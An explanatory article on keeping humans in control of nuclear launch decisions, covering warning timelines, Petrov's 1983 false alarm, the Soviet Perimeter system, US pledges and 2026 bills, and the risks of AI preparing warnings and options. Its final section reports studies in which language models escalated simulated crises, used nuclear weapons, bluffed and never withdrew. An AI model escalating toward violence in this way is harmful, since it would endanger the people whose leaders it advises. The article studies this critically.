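| Step | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Detect the missiles and confirm them by radar | 5 |
| Judge the warning and reach the president | 5 |
| Brief the president | 3 |
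| Decide | 10 |
| Send the order and launch land-based missiles before they are hit | 7 |

A submarine close to the coast could hit Washington in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave no time to decide at all.

This deadline applies only to missiles in silos, whose positions an enemy knows. American submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate hours or days later. So a president who doubts the warning can wait, at the risk of losing the silos. Defense against incoming rockets is different, because waiting for a person to approve each shot may let a rocket land.

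### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were tense. Shortly after midnight, the system showed an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

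Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also knew the system well and thought it had gone into service before it was ready. Ground radars, which should have detected the missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. Even so, he said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

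Popular accounts may overstate Petrov's role when they say he prevented a nuclear war. He couldn't launch anything himself, and several people above him would have had to believe the warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned these accounts for reasons like these. But the case is still good evidence about what makes a human check useful. Petrov had much more reason to doubt the warning than an officer with only the screen would have had, because he knew how the system could fail, had his own idea of what an attack would look like, and could compare the warning with a different kind of sensor.

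The base rate also supported him. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm one night in 1,000. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001)

or about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and the chance of an attack is surely higher in a crisis. But for an event this rare, even a system that is wrong only once in three years produces mostly false alarms.

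### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also feared the opposite failure, in which an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. To guard against this, it built Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, and put it into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from former Soviet officers and designers, whose accounts David Hoffman collected in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

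By these accounts, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for light, radiation and tremors from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If they did not, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. On their order, special rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

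Perimeter kept a human in the loop, but the officers in the bunker had very little information and could not call anyone to ask whether the explosions were real. The system used fixed rules rather than AI, so a ban on AI alone would not have affected it.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war by mistake less likely because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack can wait to see whether a warning is false. The argument is serious, but it depends on the sensors and the officers being right in a crisis.

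Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in strategy scholar Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may also be more credible because people have less control over them. That would give governments a reason to automate, or to hint that they have. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with President Trump in 2025. How the system works today is not publicly known.

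### Pledges of human control

The broadest pledges date from 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain also promised in its defense AI strategy that politicians would keep control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems used.

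The 2022 pledges are unusually strong because they include the word "informing." Read literally, it covers the officers who judge a warning and those who prepare the options, as well as the leader who chooses among them. But the pledges don't specify how much those officers must be able to check, so an officer who passes on a computer's assessment within seconds might satisfy them.

President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached a narrower understanding in Lima on November 16, 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it remains politically valuable because China had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces. But it covers only the decision, and neither side agreed to any form of inspection. Inspection would be difficult because satellites can't photograph software.

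Russia has not joined these pledges. Its nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control but includes no commitment on AI. The doctrine also lists reliable information about an incoming missile attack as one condition for possible nuclear use, so much depends on how Russian officers, or their software, assess whether information is reliable.

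In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders and transmit their orders. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already made its own pledge not to automate launches, so its vote suggests that nuclear powers would rather set this rule for themselves than accept it from others.

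### American law and the 2026 proposals

Part of the American pledge is already law. Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps critical decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, under human control, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, calls it the country's first policy on AI in these systems. The section is a statement of policy, not a ban with an enforcement procedure.

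The law became more important in June 2026, when Trump rescinded Biden's guidance on AI in national security. That guidance had prohibited, among other things, removing the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The rescission removed the most explicit prohibition in executive policy, but it does not permit an automated launch.

Some members of Congress have wanted a firmer rule since 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties proposed the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March 2026. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee based its own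 draft largely on the Coons-Reed bill.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit |
| --- | --- |
| Markey and others, 2023 | Spending federal money on a launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control |
| Slotkin, March 2026 | Using AI to carry out a launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand, June 2026 | Using AI to carry out a launch or detonation, or to select nuclear targets |
| Coons and Reed, June 2026 | Using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch |
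| Senate committee, June 2026 | Using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate |

If the law bars AI only from carrying out a launch, software may still recommend one, provided that people turn the keys, and if it bars AI only from the decision, software may still transmit the order. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines," which fits the committee's wording better than her own bill's. The committee's draft also covers autonomy in general, so it would apply to a system of fixed rules like Perimeter.

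The Arms Control Association noted that the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The draft would therefore allow software to choose which bases and cities each attack plan would hit, and the president would decide among the plans. There is a case for leaving planners some freedom, since software could save lives by detecting a town close to a target or calculating where fallout would drift. Congress could allow such checks and still forbid software to select targets.

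Gillibrand's bill would also require a senior Pentagon official to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI after realistic testing, with logs and a fallback procedure in case the software failed. Its definition of those uses mentions nuclear command, control and communications, so it could cover a program that interprets missile warnings, depending on what the defense secretary designated. Defense One (2026) reported that on the day Gillibrand proposed these safeguards, Trump signed an order for rapid AI deployment.

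It is unclear whether the committee's ban survived negotiations, and the same is true of its other AI rules. The first two titles of the December text from the U.S. House of Representatives don't include the ban, but rules on nuclear forces normally appear in a later title. If negotiators dropped it, Section 1638 would remain the main statute on the subject. Even if they kept the committee's wording, AI in nuclear targeting would still be legal.

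Other parts of the Senate draft would keep pressure on a president to decide quickly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a provision that reinforces the existing ban on cutting the land-based force below 400 deployed missiles or lowering its alert level. A president must launch these missiles before an attack arrives or risk losing them. The draft would also authorize two new shorter-range nuclear weapons, which could give another country's leaders less warning if US forces placed them nearby. But it also asks the Pentagon to brief Congress on efforts to reduce nuclear risks with Russia and China.

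### When AI prepares the warning and the options

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help process information for nuclear decisions but that people must always make those decisions. The American pledges and bills all allow some version of this arrangement, which resembles what officials have promised for conventional strikes.

A president might be woken at 3 a.m. and told with "high confidence" that 40 missiles will land in 17 minutes. The president has three attack plans and ten minutes to decide. If software classified the heat signals, merged them with the radar data, wrote the summary and drafted the plans, the president could choose freely and still have no way to notice a mistake in any of these steps.

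Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a detector on, so they have to use test launches and simulations. These may not include the next harmless event that looks like an attack, as sunlight on clouds once did. A detector can perform very well on thousands of simulated attacks and still give a confident wrong answer about something none of its developers imagined.

Merging the data can also weaken the most important existing check. If one program combines the satellite and radar signals into a single score, an officer may no longer see that the satellites show 40 missiles and the radars show none. A similar disagreement helped Petrov decide in 1983. A safer design would keep the two assessments separate until a person had seen both.

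The summary could also drop an officer's doubts, like the patrol's doubt about the launcher, and the three plans could omit a fourth option, waiting for the first impact. Planners whose job is to prepare attacks may not think of waiting as a plan, and software trained on their work may omit it too. Automation bias is likely to be strong here because the president has almost certainly never seen the system give a false alarm.

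A rule about the final decision therefore doesn't address most of the ways a mistaken launch could happen. AI would not necessarily do worse than the officers and simpler computers that now do these jobs.

### The case for AI in nuclear warning

People and older machines have made serious mistakes without AI. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on NORAD's live screens as a large Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to confirm from the sensors that it was false. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

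A program that compared each launch with recent notices could have cleared up the second case in seconds, even without advanced AI. Better software might also recognize the reflections that caused the satellite false alarm in 1983, or notice that an attack on the screen exactly matched a training file. Tools like these, which give a person new evidence, are the strongest argument for AI.

Software could also give the president more time to decide. In the timetable above, cutting the eight minutes for judging the warning and briefing the president to four would increase the time to decide from 10 minutes to 14. The president would get those extra minutes only if staff left them for the decision. Staff might instead use them to prepare more options, or come to see the faster process as normal.

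Fewer false alarms would reduce the danger even if officers became somewhat less skeptical of them. In the earlier example, a false alarm on one night in 1,000 means about 11 in 30 years. If officers wrongly accept 1 percent of them, the expected number of accepted false alarms is 0.11. If better software reduced false alarms tenfold, to 1.1 in 30 years, officers who rarely saw one might accept 5 percent of them, but the expected number accepted would still fall by half, to about 0.055. If they accepted more than 10 percent, the improvement would increase the danger. Even with the better software, about nine in ten alarms would still be false.

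The larger risk may come from AI outside the warning system. A leader can wait out a doubtful alarm because submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find. If AI made them easy to find, waiting would be much more dangerous, and an opponent might launch sooner. The same technology could therefore give one country more time to decide and its rival less. *AI Arms and Influence* also cites James Johnson's argument that shorter timelines and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signals that deterrence depends on.

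### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Drinkall used a simulated air war to measure how often language models attacked civilian sites. Two other studies looked at whether models escalate a crisis, including to nuclear war.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had a single language model play all eight invented countries in each run. On each of 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Runs began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, was the most violent and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for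 one nuclear strike.

Payne's study tested later models in a simulated contest between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two could differ, so models could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made a more severe move than the one the model chose.

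| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Number of runs | 150 (10 for each model and starting point) | 21 |
| Nuclear use | Rare | At least one battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of games |
| All-out nuclear attack | Not reported separately | Rare |

No model in Payne's study ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it knew the game would end soon. That result is worrying for a tool that might advise a leader with ten minutes to decide, though a deadline for winning a game is different from one for judging a warning.

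The two games had very different rules, so the jump from "rare" to 95 percent does not show that newer models are more warlike. Payne put two nuclear powers into a direct confrontation, while Rivera and colleagues gave eight countries many other things to do. Twenty of Payne's 21 games is too many to be luck, but all 21 shared a design that may have pushed players toward nuclear use. The models tested are also no longer the latest.

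How a model plays such games is weak evidence of how it would advise a leader. The models were told to play a national leader in a contest, and they may have treated this as fiction, drawing on novels and Cold War strategy books in which crises escalate. An adviser's job is different and includes listing the reasons to wait. The same model might recommend restraint if an official asked it whether a warning could be false.

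The studies also had no human players under the same rules, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing language models with 214 national security experts, but its fictional crisis between the United States and China was not about a nuclear launch. The models and the experts broadly agreed, although the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them considerably.

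A more relevant experiment would give experienced officials an ambiguous missile warning, let half of them consult a model, and count how many in each group chose to launch.
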